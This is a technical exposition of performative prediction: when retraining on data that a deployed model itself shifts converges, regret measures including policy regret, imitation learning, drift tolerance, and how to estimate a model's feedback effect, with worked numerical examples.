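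Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about PPAD. If developers can learn about the population only by deploying a model and seeing which model retraining returns, the number of deployments they need grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case, however much computing power they have.

Finding a stable model is still tractable when ρ is 1 or very slightly above it, but plain retraining is the wrong method. With b = −1, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while the stable point is their average, 0.5. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, developers can always compute a single stable model at ρ = 1 from a finite amount of data. Their method finds a stable mixture of models, which exists at any feedback strength, and then averages the models in it.

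These hardness results are about the worst case. If PPAD is as hard as it seems, no fast method works for every possible population. But the proof uses populations designed to encode the puzzle in their responses, and no one has shown that viewers or borrowers respond like that. Many cases with strong feedback are easy, as the two-deployment calculation above shows. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) also proves that a form of retraining that rescales the model each round can handle some kinds of arbitrarily strong feedback.

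Anagnostides and colleagues leave open the most studied case, strategic classification, in which people alter their features to get a favourable decision from a classifier. They suspect it may be easier, because people who weigh a benefit against a cost respond in a more orderly way than an arbitrary rule does. But they prove hardness for a version in which the decision-maker also sets the costs of altering features, for example through audits and fines.

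### Neural networks and sensitivity to predictions

The convergence theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not strongly convex in the parameters. A strongly convex loss has only one lowest point. Swapping two units in a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the network's loss has several equally low points. The swap also shows why distance between parameters is a poor measure of how differently two models affect users. Users see only the predictions, so both versions would affect them in the same way.

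Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, treat the data as a response to the model's predictions. They measure how far apart two models are by the average squared difference between their predictions. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the prediction. Half the squared error meets this condition with constant γ = 1, however complicated the network is.

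In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how far the data move, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For each kind of case, it squares the change in that kind's share of the data and divides by the old share, then adds up the results. A kind of case that grows from 1% to 2% of the data adds 0.01, while one that grows from 0.01% to 1.01% adds 1. If the new model brings in a kind of case that never occurred before, the divergence is infinite.

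Let s be the most that this divergence can be per unit of squared difference in predictions. Let M be the steepest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction, and let C be the largest factor by which any deployment can make a kind of case rarer than it was originally. Mofakhami and colleagues prove that retraining multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most

√(Cs) · M/γ.

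If this quantity is below 1, retraining converges to a single set of predictions, though not necessarily a single set of parameters. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C from the formula by measuring the difference in predictions on the deployed model's own data. They also proved that retraining does not converge on some problems above the new threshold.

The full result requires that for any two models, some available model makes the blend of their predictions, which is generally false for networks of a fixed size. Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for networks trained with squared error. If twice the factor above is below 1, the predictions come close to those of an ideal stable model. How close depends on how well the network can approximate the best possible predictor.

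Keeping the earth mover's distance would be simpler, but a counterexample shows that retraining may then fail to converge. Each model is a multiplier k between 1 and 3, and deploying it moves everyone's feature to a value proportional to k. The loss favours one fixed prediction, so the next multiplier is 3.75/k, and retraining can alternate between 1.5 and 2.5. This happens however small the sensitivity is, because the models become steeper as the feature moves become smaller. The earth mover's distance counts a tiny change in a feature as tiny, even when a steep model gives very different predictions for the old and new values.

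Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theory on credit records with a network of 6 hidden units. In the simulation, the lender rejects each applicant with a probability of r plus the predicted risk, which is capped at 1 − r. Rejected applicants replace their easily changed features, such as the number of open credit lines, with those of another applicant chosen at random. Retraining converged at r = 0.7 and r = 0.9, as the theory predicts, including with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. The researchers suggest that the stable network relies less on the features applicants can change.

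The guarantee for networks requires r above about 0.67, so it covers only lenders that reject every kind of applicant at least two-thirds of the time. At r = 0.9, the chance of rejection is between 90% and 100% whichever model the lender deploys. Convergence is less surprising when the model has so little influence over who gets rejected.

Cutoffs still violate the assumptions, even when people's scores are evenly spread. If a lender raises every prediction by 0.01, about 1% of borrowers cross the cutoff, and the χ² divergence is roughly proportional to the increase. The theorem's limit on the divergence is s times the square of the increase, or 0.0001s. If the increase is ten times smaller, the divergence falls tenfold but the limit falls a hundredfold, so no value of s is large enough for every increase. Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that people often react to decisions rather than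 predictions, but leave that case to future work.

Large models, such as those behind chatbots, break further assumptions. Their users write things that nobody wrote before the model appeared, which makes the χ² divergence infinite. Some groups of users may leave altogether, as the non-native speakers did with voice assistants, and then C is infinite too. The theorem also assumes that each retraining finds the best model of its kind, but developers of large networks stop at whatever model their training run has reached. Language models also usually train on a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The slope of that loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so M is infinite.

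## How fast the target can move before learning falls behind

The convergence theorem covers data that change only when the model changes. But tastes, prices and seasons also change the data, moving the stable point while developers are still retraining towards it. The model may then never reach the stable point, however often they retrain, so what matters is how far behind it stays.

### Static regret, dynamic regret and path length

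In machine-learning theory, online learning is the study of learners that must act in every round before seeing how well they did. Researchers measure a learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of some comparator.

Suppose a series of videos keeps its place in the feed, but holidays and news change how long people watch. The platform guesses 10 seconds in the first week, then predicts the previous week's average watch time each week after that. The loss is half the squared error, leaving out the variation between viewers, which adds the same amount whatever the platform predicts.

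| Week | Average watch time | Platform's prediction | Platform's loss | Loss of always predicting 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 16 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 22.5 | 9 |

The best single prediction for all three weeks would have been 13, with a loss of 9, so the platform's static regret is 22.5 − 9 = 13.5. Dynamic regret uses a comparator that may change every round. The best such comparator predicts 10, 16 and 13 and has no loss, so the dynamic regret is 22.5. The path length is the total distance that the target moves, here 6 + 3 = 9. *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) defines dynamic regret against any sequence of comparators, which makes static regret the special case in which the comparator never moves.

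A learner does well in the long run if its regret is sublinear, meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round falls toward zero. Sublinear static regret is easier to achieve than sublinear dynamic regret, but a learner that achieves it can still fail seriously. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that follows lanes well but is bad at avoiding collisions. Its static regret can be low because it does well on average. Low dynamic regret would mean that the car does about as well as any policy available to it in the situations it is actually meeting.

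Low dynamic regret is sometimes impossible. If the target jumps to a random point between −10 and 10 in every round, no learner can anticipate it, and the squared error averages at least 33 per round. Guarantees for dynamic regret therefore depend on how much the target moves. Martin Zinkevich proved an early one in 2003 for gradient descent, which moves the model a small step in the direction that lowers the latest loss. With the best step size, the standard bound in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) comes to

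dynamic regret ≤ DG√(5PT),

where T is the number of rounds, D the width of the permitted range, G the steepest slope of the loss and P the path length plus 1. If the number of rounds quadruples and the path length stays the same, the bound only doubles, so the average regret halves. If the target moves the same distance every round, P grows along with T and the average bound never falls to zero. Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi (2015) put the budget on changes in the loss function itself instead of on movements of its lowest point.

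### When the learner's own moves set the path

These bounds are informative when something like the weather moves the target, because developers can estimate its path length without knowing which models they will deploy. They can't do this with self-induced shift, because the path length depends on how they update the model. In the navigation service, for example, a forecast of θ leads to a delay of 1 − 1.2θ. Exact retraining makes the delay swing ever more widely, so the path length grows without limit. If each update moves the forecast only halfway to the latest delay, with the same road and drivers, the forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, the delays are 1, 0.4, 0.46 and 0.454, and the total path length is 0.67.

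A short path doesn't mean the learner is doing well either. A platform that never retrains its cooking-video model keeps predicting 10 seconds for videos that people watch for 15. The target never moves, so the path length is zero, but the platform's loss is 12.5 every round. This doesn't contradict Zinkevich's theorem, which covers gradient descent, because gradient descent would have changed the prediction. *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) concludes that bounds based on a variation budget are hard to interpret when the losses respond to the learner. The learner has to keep both its current loss and the target's movement small, and its choices affect both.

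### Continuous Online Learning

Cheng and colleagues proposed a different setup, Continuous Online Learning, in which the loss function depends on the model the learner deploys. In each round the learner deploys a model φ and then faces a loss function that scores every possible model θ, written Risk(θ, D(φ)) in the earlier notation. The same φ must always produce the same loss function, and the slope of that function must change continuously with φ. The learner's observations may be noisy, but regret is still calculated from the true losses.

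Cheng and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, achieving sublinear dynamic regret in this setup is equivalent to finding an equilibrium, which here is a stable point. Dynamic regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the deployed model's loss and the lowest loss any model could have had on the same data. This gap is zero exactly when the deployed model is stable. If dynamic regret after 10,000 rounds is 200, the average gap is 0.02, so at least one deployed model had a gap of 0.02 or less. Conversely, a learner that has found a stable point can keep deploying it and add no further regret. Achieving sublinear dynamic regret is therefore as hard in general as finding a stable point, and the hardness results for strong feedback apply to it too.

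A particular problem's difficulty depends largely on a ratio that works like the feedback strength ρ and never exceeds ρ under the convergence theorem's assumptions. Lee and colleagues compare this to a game of pursuit and evasion, in which a ratio below 1 means the target always moves less than its pursuer.

When ρ is below 1, exact retraining changes the model by less each round, and the target's path is finite too. If the first retraining changes the model by d, the path length is at most

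ρd + ρ²d + ρ³d + … = ρd/(1 − ρ).

In the cooking example, d is 5 seconds and ρ is 0.5, so the bound is 5 seconds, which is exactly how far the target moves, from 15 to 20. The gaps between prediction and outcome are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. The platform's total dynamic regret is half the sum of their squares, or 16.7, no matter how long the platform continues. If b were 0.95 and the first gap were still 5 seconds, the path length would be 95 seconds and the total regret 128.

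When the ratio is exactly 1, the series may not shrink, but Cheng and colleagues show that other algorithms can still achieve sublinear dynamic regret. When the ratio is above 1, they know of no efficient algorithm that works in general, although they can always handle a model with a single parameter.

### Imitation learning

Continuous Online Learning grew out of work on robots that learn by imitating an expert. A robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, determines which states (situations) it gets into. A car that learned only from people driving in the middle of the road may make a small steering error and drift towards the edge, a situation its training data didn't cover.

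Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a well-known remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The robot drives with its current policy and makes its own mistakes. An expert then labels each state the robot visited with the action it should have taken, and the next policy trains on all the data collected so far. The shift in this retraining loop comes entirely from the robot's own actions.

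DAgger's original guarantee concerned static regret, but many researchers assumed that the policies would also converge. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, disproved this with a two-step task. A robot starts at position 0 and takes an action x, which moves it to position kx. The correct second action equals its new position, but its policy can only repeat x. The policy x = 0 is perfect because the robot stays at 0, where 0 is the correct action.

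Suppose k is 10 and the first policy is x = 1. The robot lands at 10, where the right action is 10, so the second policy is 10. That policy takes the robot to 100. The third policy is 55, the average of the two corrections, 10 and 100. The fourth is 220, and the policies keep getting worse.

The static comparison makes this failure hard to see. Over the four rounds, the robot's squared errors total about 4.2 million. The perfect policy would do worse on the recorded positions, with a total of about 5.2 million, but a robot using it would never have gone to those positions. Policy regret avoids this mistake because it evaluates the alternative as if it had run from the start. Dynamic regret does reveal the failure, because in each round some policy would have fitted that round's position perfectly. The dynamic regret is therefore the full 4.2 million and is still rising.

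This task follows the rule z = a + bθ with a = 0 and b = k. Cheng and Boots prove that the policies converge when the corresponding ratio is below 1. But keeping all the old data makes convergence slow. At k = 0.5, the policy is still 5.6% of its original distance from zero after 100 rounds of retraining. Retraining on only the latest data would bring it closer to zero than that in five rounds.

Developers can increase the curvature of the loss by choosing a different loss, but how strongly a robot's actions affect the states it reaches depends on the robot and its surroundings. If small changes in steering lead to entirely different routes, the ratio may be far above 1. Lee, Cheng and colleagues (2019) show in *Continuous Online Learning and New Insights to Online Imitation Learning* that when the ratio is below 1, exactly one policy is the best available on the states it visits. This holds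 even if no available policy can match the expert, as is usual in practice.

### Adding external drift

In its basic form, Continuous Online Learning excludes external drift, because the same model must always meet the same loss function. Cheng and colleagues also studied a version in which each round adds some outside change, provided that the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Jaewook Lee and Tijana Zrnic go further in *Partially Performative Prediction*, where the data in round t are a mixture:

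Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, Pₜ is an external part that may change every round, and αₜ is the external share. Write sₜ for the stable point of round t, where retraining would settle if the external part and its share stopped changing. Lee and Zrnic prove that one round of exact retraining satisfies

‖θₜ₊₁ − sₜ‖ ≤ (1 − αₜ)ρ ‖θₜ − sₜ‖.

Retraining therefore brings the model closer to the current stable point whenever (1 − αₜ)ρ is below 1, but the stable point moves to sₜ₊₁ before the new model has produced any data.

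Let c be the largest value of (1 − αₜ)ρ in any round, and let δ be the most that the stable point moves per round. If the model starts a round at distance e from the stable point, it starts the next at a distance of at most ce + δ. Repeating this brings the bound to the value that reproduces itself, e = ce + δ, so the lasting lag is at most

δ/(1 − c).

If the stable point moves by 0.1 per round, the lag can be as large as 0.2 at a contraction factor of 0.5 and 2.0 at a factor of 0.95. Further retraining on the latest data does not remove this lag.

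The rule z = a + bθ reaches this limit if b is positive and a rises steadily. With b = −0.95, a steady drift of 0.1 leaves a lag of only 0.05, because the model's overshooting partly offsets the movement. If the stable point instead jumped up and down by 0.1 in alternate rounds, the lag would return to 2.0.

Strong feedback also makes the stable point move faster. The stable point is a/(1 − b), so if a rises by 0.1 per round and b is 0.95, the stable point rises by 2 per round and the lag is 40. At b = 0.5, the same rise in a leaves a lag of 0.4. Developers who watch only their prediction errors would miss most of the lag, because the error in any round is 1 − b times the lag, or 2 when the lag is 40. The loss in this example depends only on the error, so the immediate harm is smaller than the size of the lag would suggest. The lag matters more if the drift stops, since the deployed model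 will then keep moving for many rounds.

Adding up the distances over all rounds gives the regret bound of Lee and Zrnic:

regret ≤ L/(1 − c) × (initial distance + path length of the stable points),

where L is the most that a model's loss on its own data can change per unit of change in the model. The comparator here is the moving stable point, so low regret means that the model kept up with it, even if the stable point is itself a poor model.

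### A large external share

Retraining converges more easily when some of the data are external and stay the same, for example when a quarter of the records come from people who never see the predictions. If the external data keep changing, a larger share of them also moves the stable point further. Suppose the average outcome is (1 − α)(a + bθ) + αp, where p is the average of the external data and rises by 1 per round. The lag then settles at the following values.

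| External share α | Lag with b = 0.5 | Lag with b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | runs away |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Retraining converges without external data when feedback is weak, so increasing the share of external data only makes tracking worse. When feedback is strong, retraining needs some external data to keep up with the target, and a larger share shortens the lag.

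Lee and Zrnic tested both effects in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people. Some simulated applicants adjusted their features to get a better score, while an external group did not respond to the model. When the external group's average features stayed fixed, regret was lowest with only external applicants. But when they were redrawn at random every round, regret was lowest if the external share shrank fastest. Random redrawing is a harsh test because last round's data are no help in predicting the next external group, whereas seasons and fashions usually change more gradually.

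Following the moving optimal point is harder. Lee and Zrnic's method deploys two slightly different models at once, for example to two halves of the population, and compares their losses. Its regret bound multiplies the path length by √T, where T is the number of rounds, and by the number of parameters. Over 10,000 rounds with one parameter, the optimal point would have to move much less than 100 units in total for the bound to guarantee a small average regret. The guarantee also holds only if performative risk is bowl-shaped, which is more likely when the external share is larger.

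### How much drift a given supply of data allows

The lag calculation assumes that developers see the full distribution of data in every round. With a limited number of records, they have to choose how far back to look. A few recent records give a noisy estimate, and a long history includes records that are out of date.

David Helmbold and Philip Long began the study of this trade-off in the early 1990s. In their setting, a learner receives one labelled example at a time, and the correct label may change on a share Δ of all cases between one example and the next. The goal is to keep the learner's error rate below some level ε (here ε does not mean sensitivity). The difficulty also depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. The learner needs roughly d/ε examples to reach error ε. While it collects them, the labels can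 change on a share of cases up to Δd/ε. That share must not exceed ε, so Δ can be at most about ε²/d.

*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) reports that Long later proved learners can tolerate drift of this order. It also describes Helmbold and Long's proof that no learner can tolerate much more for some common kinds of rule, including those that separate cases by a weighted sum of their features. For such a rule with ten features, no learner can guarantee an error of 1% or less if the correct label may change on one case in 1,800 between examples.

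Real labels rarely follow any available rule exactly, and then the tolerable drift is smaller. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the trade-off for a learner that uses the latest r records. Up to constant factors, its error above the best available rule is

√(d/r) + rΔ,

where the first part comes from having few records and the second from their age. Δ now measures the change in the whole distribution per record. The best r makes the total proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3), so halving the error requires drift eight times slower.

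Suppose that d is 10, the constants are 1, and the distribution shifts by 1% a day. For a lender with 1,000 records a day, the drift is 0.00001 per record, the best window is about 2,900 records, or three days, and the excess error is about 9%. With 100 records a day, the best window is six days and the excess error is 19%. To get back to 9% at that rate, the distribution would have to shift ten times more slowly, by 0.1% a day. Waiting longer between versions would not help, because the extra records would bring more drift.

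The lender does not need to know the drift rate in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal give an algorithm that starts with the latest record and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares the latest r records with the latest 2r, and it stops when they differ by more than chance would explain. Its error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee.

Limits on computing time can lower the tolerable speed further. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) study labels that follow a weighted-sum rule but flip at random, each with a probability below one half. With unlimited computing, the excess error can shrink in proportion to Δ^(1/2), as it does without noise. Their fast algorithm achieves only Δ^(1/3), and they prove that no fast algorithm can improve on that exponent if a widely used conjecture about computational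 hardness holds. For a drift Δ of one in a million, the excess errors would be 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring other factors.

All these learners face drift that they did not cause. The impossibility results still hold when the learner can also influence the data, because those settings include the case where its influence is zero. The guarantees do not automatically carry over, because a model trained on earlier data then affects the later data.

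Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, cover both kinds of shift for a learner that updates its model a little after every record. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, the average squared distance from the moving stable point is, up to a constant factor, at most

ησ²/μ + (δ/(μη))².

Here η is the step size, σ² the variance of the noise, μ the curvature of the loss and δ the movement of the stable point per record. Larger steps let more noise into the prediction, but smaller steps make it lag further behind the stable point. Suppose watch times vary by 10 seconds around their average and the stable point moves 0.01 seconds per viewer. Without feedback, μ is 1, the best step moves the prediction 1.3% of the way to each new watch time, and the typical distance from the stable point is about 1.4 seconds. With b = 0.95, each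 record pulls the prediction towards the stable point only a twentieth as strongly, so μ is effectively 0.05. Even with the best step size, the prediction is then typically about 10 seconds from the stable point.

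## What low regret means when the learner produced the data

Low static regret is easier to achieve than low dynamic regret, and Farina and Perdomo proved in 2026 that it still leads to a form of stability. If developers run any algorithm with sublinear static regret and then choose at random among the models it deployed, that random choice approaches a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data those models produced. The theorem assumes nothing about how people respond to the models, so it holds for cutoffs and for feedback of any strength.

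### Stable mixtures from no-regret learning

An algorithm is called no-regret if its static regret is sublinear whatever losses it meets. After T rounds, give each of the T deployed models an equal chance of being chosen. The theorem states that

mixture's average loss ≤ any single model's average loss on the mixture's data + regret/T.

If developers could see the full distribution of data in every round, this would follow almost directly from the definitions. The mixture's average loss is the total loss of the deployed models divided by T. A single model's average loss on the mixture's data is its total loss over the same rounds divided by T. Static regret is the difference between those totals.

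In practice, developers see only a sample from each distribution. But they fix each model before its data arrive, so every record is an unbiased draw from the distribution that the model produces. Nobody can predict from earlier rounds whether the next sample will make the model's loss look too low or too high, and these errors average out to zero. The argument also holds when people react to the model, because no-regret guarantees already allow for an opponent who sees each model before choosing the loss.

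The hardness results for strong feedback concern single models, which must solve θ = G(θ). They don't apply to mixtures, which only have to do well on average. In a follow-up paper, Farina and Perdomo prove that stable mixtures exist using the minimax theorem, which concerns contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Here, the developers choose a mixture, and a critic then names a rival model, aiming for a lower loss on the mixture's data. If the critic had to go first, the developers could deploy the rival, and the critic would gain nothing. For convex losses, the minimax theorem implies that the developers can do essentially as well going first, provided they may randomize.

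The theorem covers losses on which ordinary retraining fails, such as the trading program's straight-line loss. Gradient descent with the step sizes that Farina and Perdomo use would take the program through positions of 1, −1, 0.41, −0.06 and 0, where it would stay. However, the algorithms they apply all require a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

### Training on all the data so far

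In the tutoring example, all students graduate (z = 0) if the predicted dropout risk is above ½ and all drop out (z = 1) otherwise, so no single prediction is stable. The table compares a school that retrains on last year's data with one that retrains on all its data so far. Under squared error, the second school predicts the average of all past outcomes.

| Year | Latest data: prediction | Outcome | Loss | All data: prediction | Outcome | Loss |
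|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

Both schools see dropouts every other year, so the best fixed prediction on either record is ½, with a loss of 0.25 a year. Over 100 years, the school that uses only the latest data has a total loss of 100 and a static regret of 75. The school that uses all its data has a total loss of about 27.5 and a static regret of about 2.5. A random choice among its 100 predictions is therefore stable to within 0.025.

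The school's forecasts remain inaccurate under the stable mixture. Predictions close to ½ are wrong by about ½ every year, and half of the year groups still drop out. The average loss in this example approaches 0.25, the lowest possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that in general.

Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. Whether the methods do prevent them depends on what counts as running away. In the earlier runaway loop, where z = 1 + 1.2θ and θ is capped at 10, retraining on the latest data takes the model from 0 to the cap in seven rounds. Training on all the data takes about 160 rounds to reach the same cap. Ending at the cap satisfies the theorem because the outcomes there are above 10, so no permitted model would fit them better.

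### When the record misjudges the alternatives

Scoring every alternative on the data that the deployed models produced can be misleading, as a case constructed by Perdomo shows. In a lending version of the case, the true chance of default is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A lender alternates at random between forecasting 50% and slightly more than 50%. About half its borrowers default, and its squared error averages 0.25. No fixed forecast does noticeably better on that data, so the mixture is stable. A forecast of 0% looks twice as bad, with a loss of 0.50. But if the lender had deployed that forecast, only 1% of borrowers would have been expected to default, and the expected loss would have been 0.01.

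But if the lender had always forecast 0%, only 1% of borrowers would have defaulted, and the loss would have been 0.01. The lender has almost no static regret, yet its loss is 25 times as high as it needed to be.

High static regret doesn't prove that a model is a poor choice either. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) gives an example in which people alter their features in response to a classifier. The better of two classifiers loses 0.20 per round, but its static regret is at least 0.15 per round because another classifier would have done much better on the records that the first one produced. The worse one loses 0.25 per round and has sublinear static regret. In this case, any learner with low static regret must do worse in the long run than it could have done.

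### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that lets the world react to the alternative too. Write Dₜ(θ₁, …, θₜ) for the distribution of data in round t after developers have deployed models θ₁ to θₜ. Then

static regret = Σ Risk(θₜ, Dₜ(θ₁, …, θₜ)) − min over θ of Σ Risk(θ, Dₜ(θ₁, …, θₜ)),

policy regret = Σ Risk(θₜ, Dₜ(θ₁, …, θₜ)) − min over θ of Σ Risk(θ, Dₜ(θ, …, θ)).

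Policy regret differs from standard regret only in that it evaluates the alternative model on the data that would have arisen if developers had deployed it from the start. If the data depend only on the current model, the best alternative is an optimal point. Sublinear policy regret then means that the learner's average loss approaches the optimal point's loss or falls below it.

Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can achieve low static regret by raising the losses of the actions it is compared with. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the opponent sets every action's loss to 1, the maximum, in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action suffers the maximum loss, but so does every alternative when judged on the same recorded losses, so the learner's static regret stops growing.

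The paper also proves that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. For any learner, the opponent picks an action that the learner has some chance of taking first. If the learner takes it in round 1, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, every action has zero loss. With two actions, the opponent can pick one that the learner takes first at least half the time, so the expected loss over 1,000 rounds is about 500 or more. Always taking the other action would have led to zero loss. Static regret is zero in either case, because all actions have the same loss within each round.

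This opponent is tailored to the learner, and few user populations would hold one early mistake against a company forever. But the proof shows that any guarantee about policy regret needs an assumption about how long a decision's effects last.

For an opponent that remembers only the last m actions, Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a batch of rounds and pass the batch's average loss to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. During the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent may still be reacting to the previous action. After that, the losses are the same as if the learner had always taken the current action. Longer batches reduce the share of misleading rounds but leave fewer batches to learn from. For a learner that chooses among a fixed number of actions and sees only the loss of the one it took, the best batch length over T rounds grows as T^(1/3) and policy regret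 as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a million rounds would call for batches of about 100 rounds and give an average policy regret of about 0.01 per round.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that later work proved the T^(2/3) rate to be the best possible in this setting. It also describes an opponent with a memory of only two rounds. A player who keeps repeating one action earns ½ each round. Switching after two identical actions earns 1, but any action that follows two different ones earns nothing. The player who never switches has static regret of about ½ per round, since a switch would have earned more in any single round. A player who alternates between two actions has almost no static regret but earns almost nothing.

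Real users mostly pursue their own interests instead of trying to make a learner do badly. The same paper proves that when two self-interested players both use no-regret algorithms that change only slightly in response to the last few moves, both also have low policy regret. But its version of policy regret replaces only those last few moves, so it misses reactions that build up over many rounds.

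Low regret is also possible without a strict memory limit if the influence of past decisions fades. *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg, 2022) studies convex losses when the effect of each past decision shrinks by a constant factor every round. In their version of performative prediction, policy regret grows only as √T. But they assume that the learner knows both how quickly the influence fades and how the data respond to each model, which developers usually have to estimate. They also prove that, with a fixed memory length, any algorithm's worst-case regret grows in proportion to that length.

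### Stateful environments

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) brought this kind of memory into the theory of retraining. Its environments are stateful, meaning that the new distribution depends on the previous distribution as well as on the deployed model. In one of its examples, a fixed share of the data responds to the latest model each round, while the rest stays as it was. In another, some groups of loan applicants learn about a new model immediately and others only after several rounds.

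Memory makes it harder for retraining to converge. Suppose the outcome is 1, plus 0.6 times the previous outcome, plus 0.6 times the deployed θ. Retraining sets θ equal to the previous outcome, so the two coefficients add up to 1.2. The successive models are then 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.64, the same as in the runaway case without memory.

Brown and colleagues use one number, ε, to limit how strongly the previous distribution and the model each affect the next distribution. They prove that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. For squared error, this means ε must be below ½, whereas it would only have to be below 1 if the previous distribution had no effect. Retraining then reaches a stable pair, made up of a distribution that no longer changes while the model is in use and a model with the lowest loss on that distribution.

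Developers could instead wait for people to finish adapting before they retrain. Brown and colleagues simulated this with credit records and three groups of applicants. One group responded to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Unless applicants responded very strongly, retraining every third round converged after fewer retrainings than retraining every round, but took more rounds. Waiting only slightly improved fairness between the groups. In the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when developers retrained every round, and 2.09% more when they waited.

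An optimal model in this setting has the lowest long-run loss, measured after the population has settled under that model. The bound on its distance from a stable model becomes 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)), which grows without limit as ε approaches 1. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this definition covers only deploying one model forever, which leaves out plans that change the model as the population changes.

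Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to stateful environments and let the data depend on the whole history in any way. They prove that a no-regret algorithm produces a stable sequence, meaning that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that the sequence produced. The guarantee covers only that data. Deploying the same models again, in random order, could produce quite different data, because the population would start from a different state. The theorem also covers the opponent who never forgives a bad first action. A learner that takes that action loses 1 in every later round, but its sequence still counts as stable.

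### From low regret to good performance

Developers who measure low static regret might argue as follows:

1. On the recorded data, no fixed model would have had a much lower loss than the deployed models.
2. A fixed model's loss on the recorded data equals the loss it would have had if developers had deployed it throughout.
3. At least one fixed model would have had a low loss if developers had deployed it throughout.
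4. Therefore, the deployed system's loss is low.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A no-regret algorithm makes the first premise true, and the third depends on which models are available. The second holds under external drift, because a private forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather, so the same record can be used to score every forecast. The second premise generally fails under self-induced shift. In the lending example, premises 1 and 3 are true, since a constant forecast of 0% would have lost only 0.01. But that forecast's loss on the record is 0.50, while the deployed system's is 0.25.

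Low policy regret would support the conclusion without premise 2, but developers can't calculate policy regret from their records alone, for the same reason they can't check whether a model is optimal.

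## Measuring how strongly a deployed model moves its data

To work out how another model would have performed, developers need to know how strongly their deployments change the data. In the rule z = a + bθ, this strength is b, and its size also determines whether retraining converges.

### Why logs are rarely enough

A rise in the cooking videos' watch time looks the same in a log whether the ranking or a fashion caused it. A prediction of 10 seconds and an average of 15 fit both b = 0.5 with a = 10 and b = 0 with a = 15. More rounds don't show which is right, because a may change between them, so each round adds one observation and one more unknown value of a.

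Developers could instead check whether individual videos with higher predictions do better than their features would suggest, but only if the stored predictions vary among videos with the same features. In most models they don't, because the model calculates the prediction from those features. Suppose a platform predicts 2 seconds of watch time for each point of a quality score x, and people watch for 2x seconds on average. Quality may explain all 2x seconds, or it may explain only x seconds while the prediction adds half its own value, since x + 0.5(2x) = 2x. Videos with the same score always get the same prediction, so the log fits both explanations.

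Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe cases where a log is enough to measure how predictions affect outcomes, as long as developers recorded each prediction with its features and outcome. It helps if the predictions are partly random, take only a few distinct values, or depend on the features in a more complicated way than the outcomes do. A log isn't guaranteed to be enough when the predictions vary continuously and contain no randomness.

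### Comparisons that isolate the model's effect

Developers can create the missing variation by deploying two predictions at once. If a random half of the viewers get the feed under θ = 10 and the rest get it under θ = 12, the two groups' average watch times are 15 and 16 seconds, so b is 0.5. If cooking then becomes fashionable and everyone watches for 3 seconds longer, the averages rise to 18 and 19 seconds, and the estimate of b is still 0.5.

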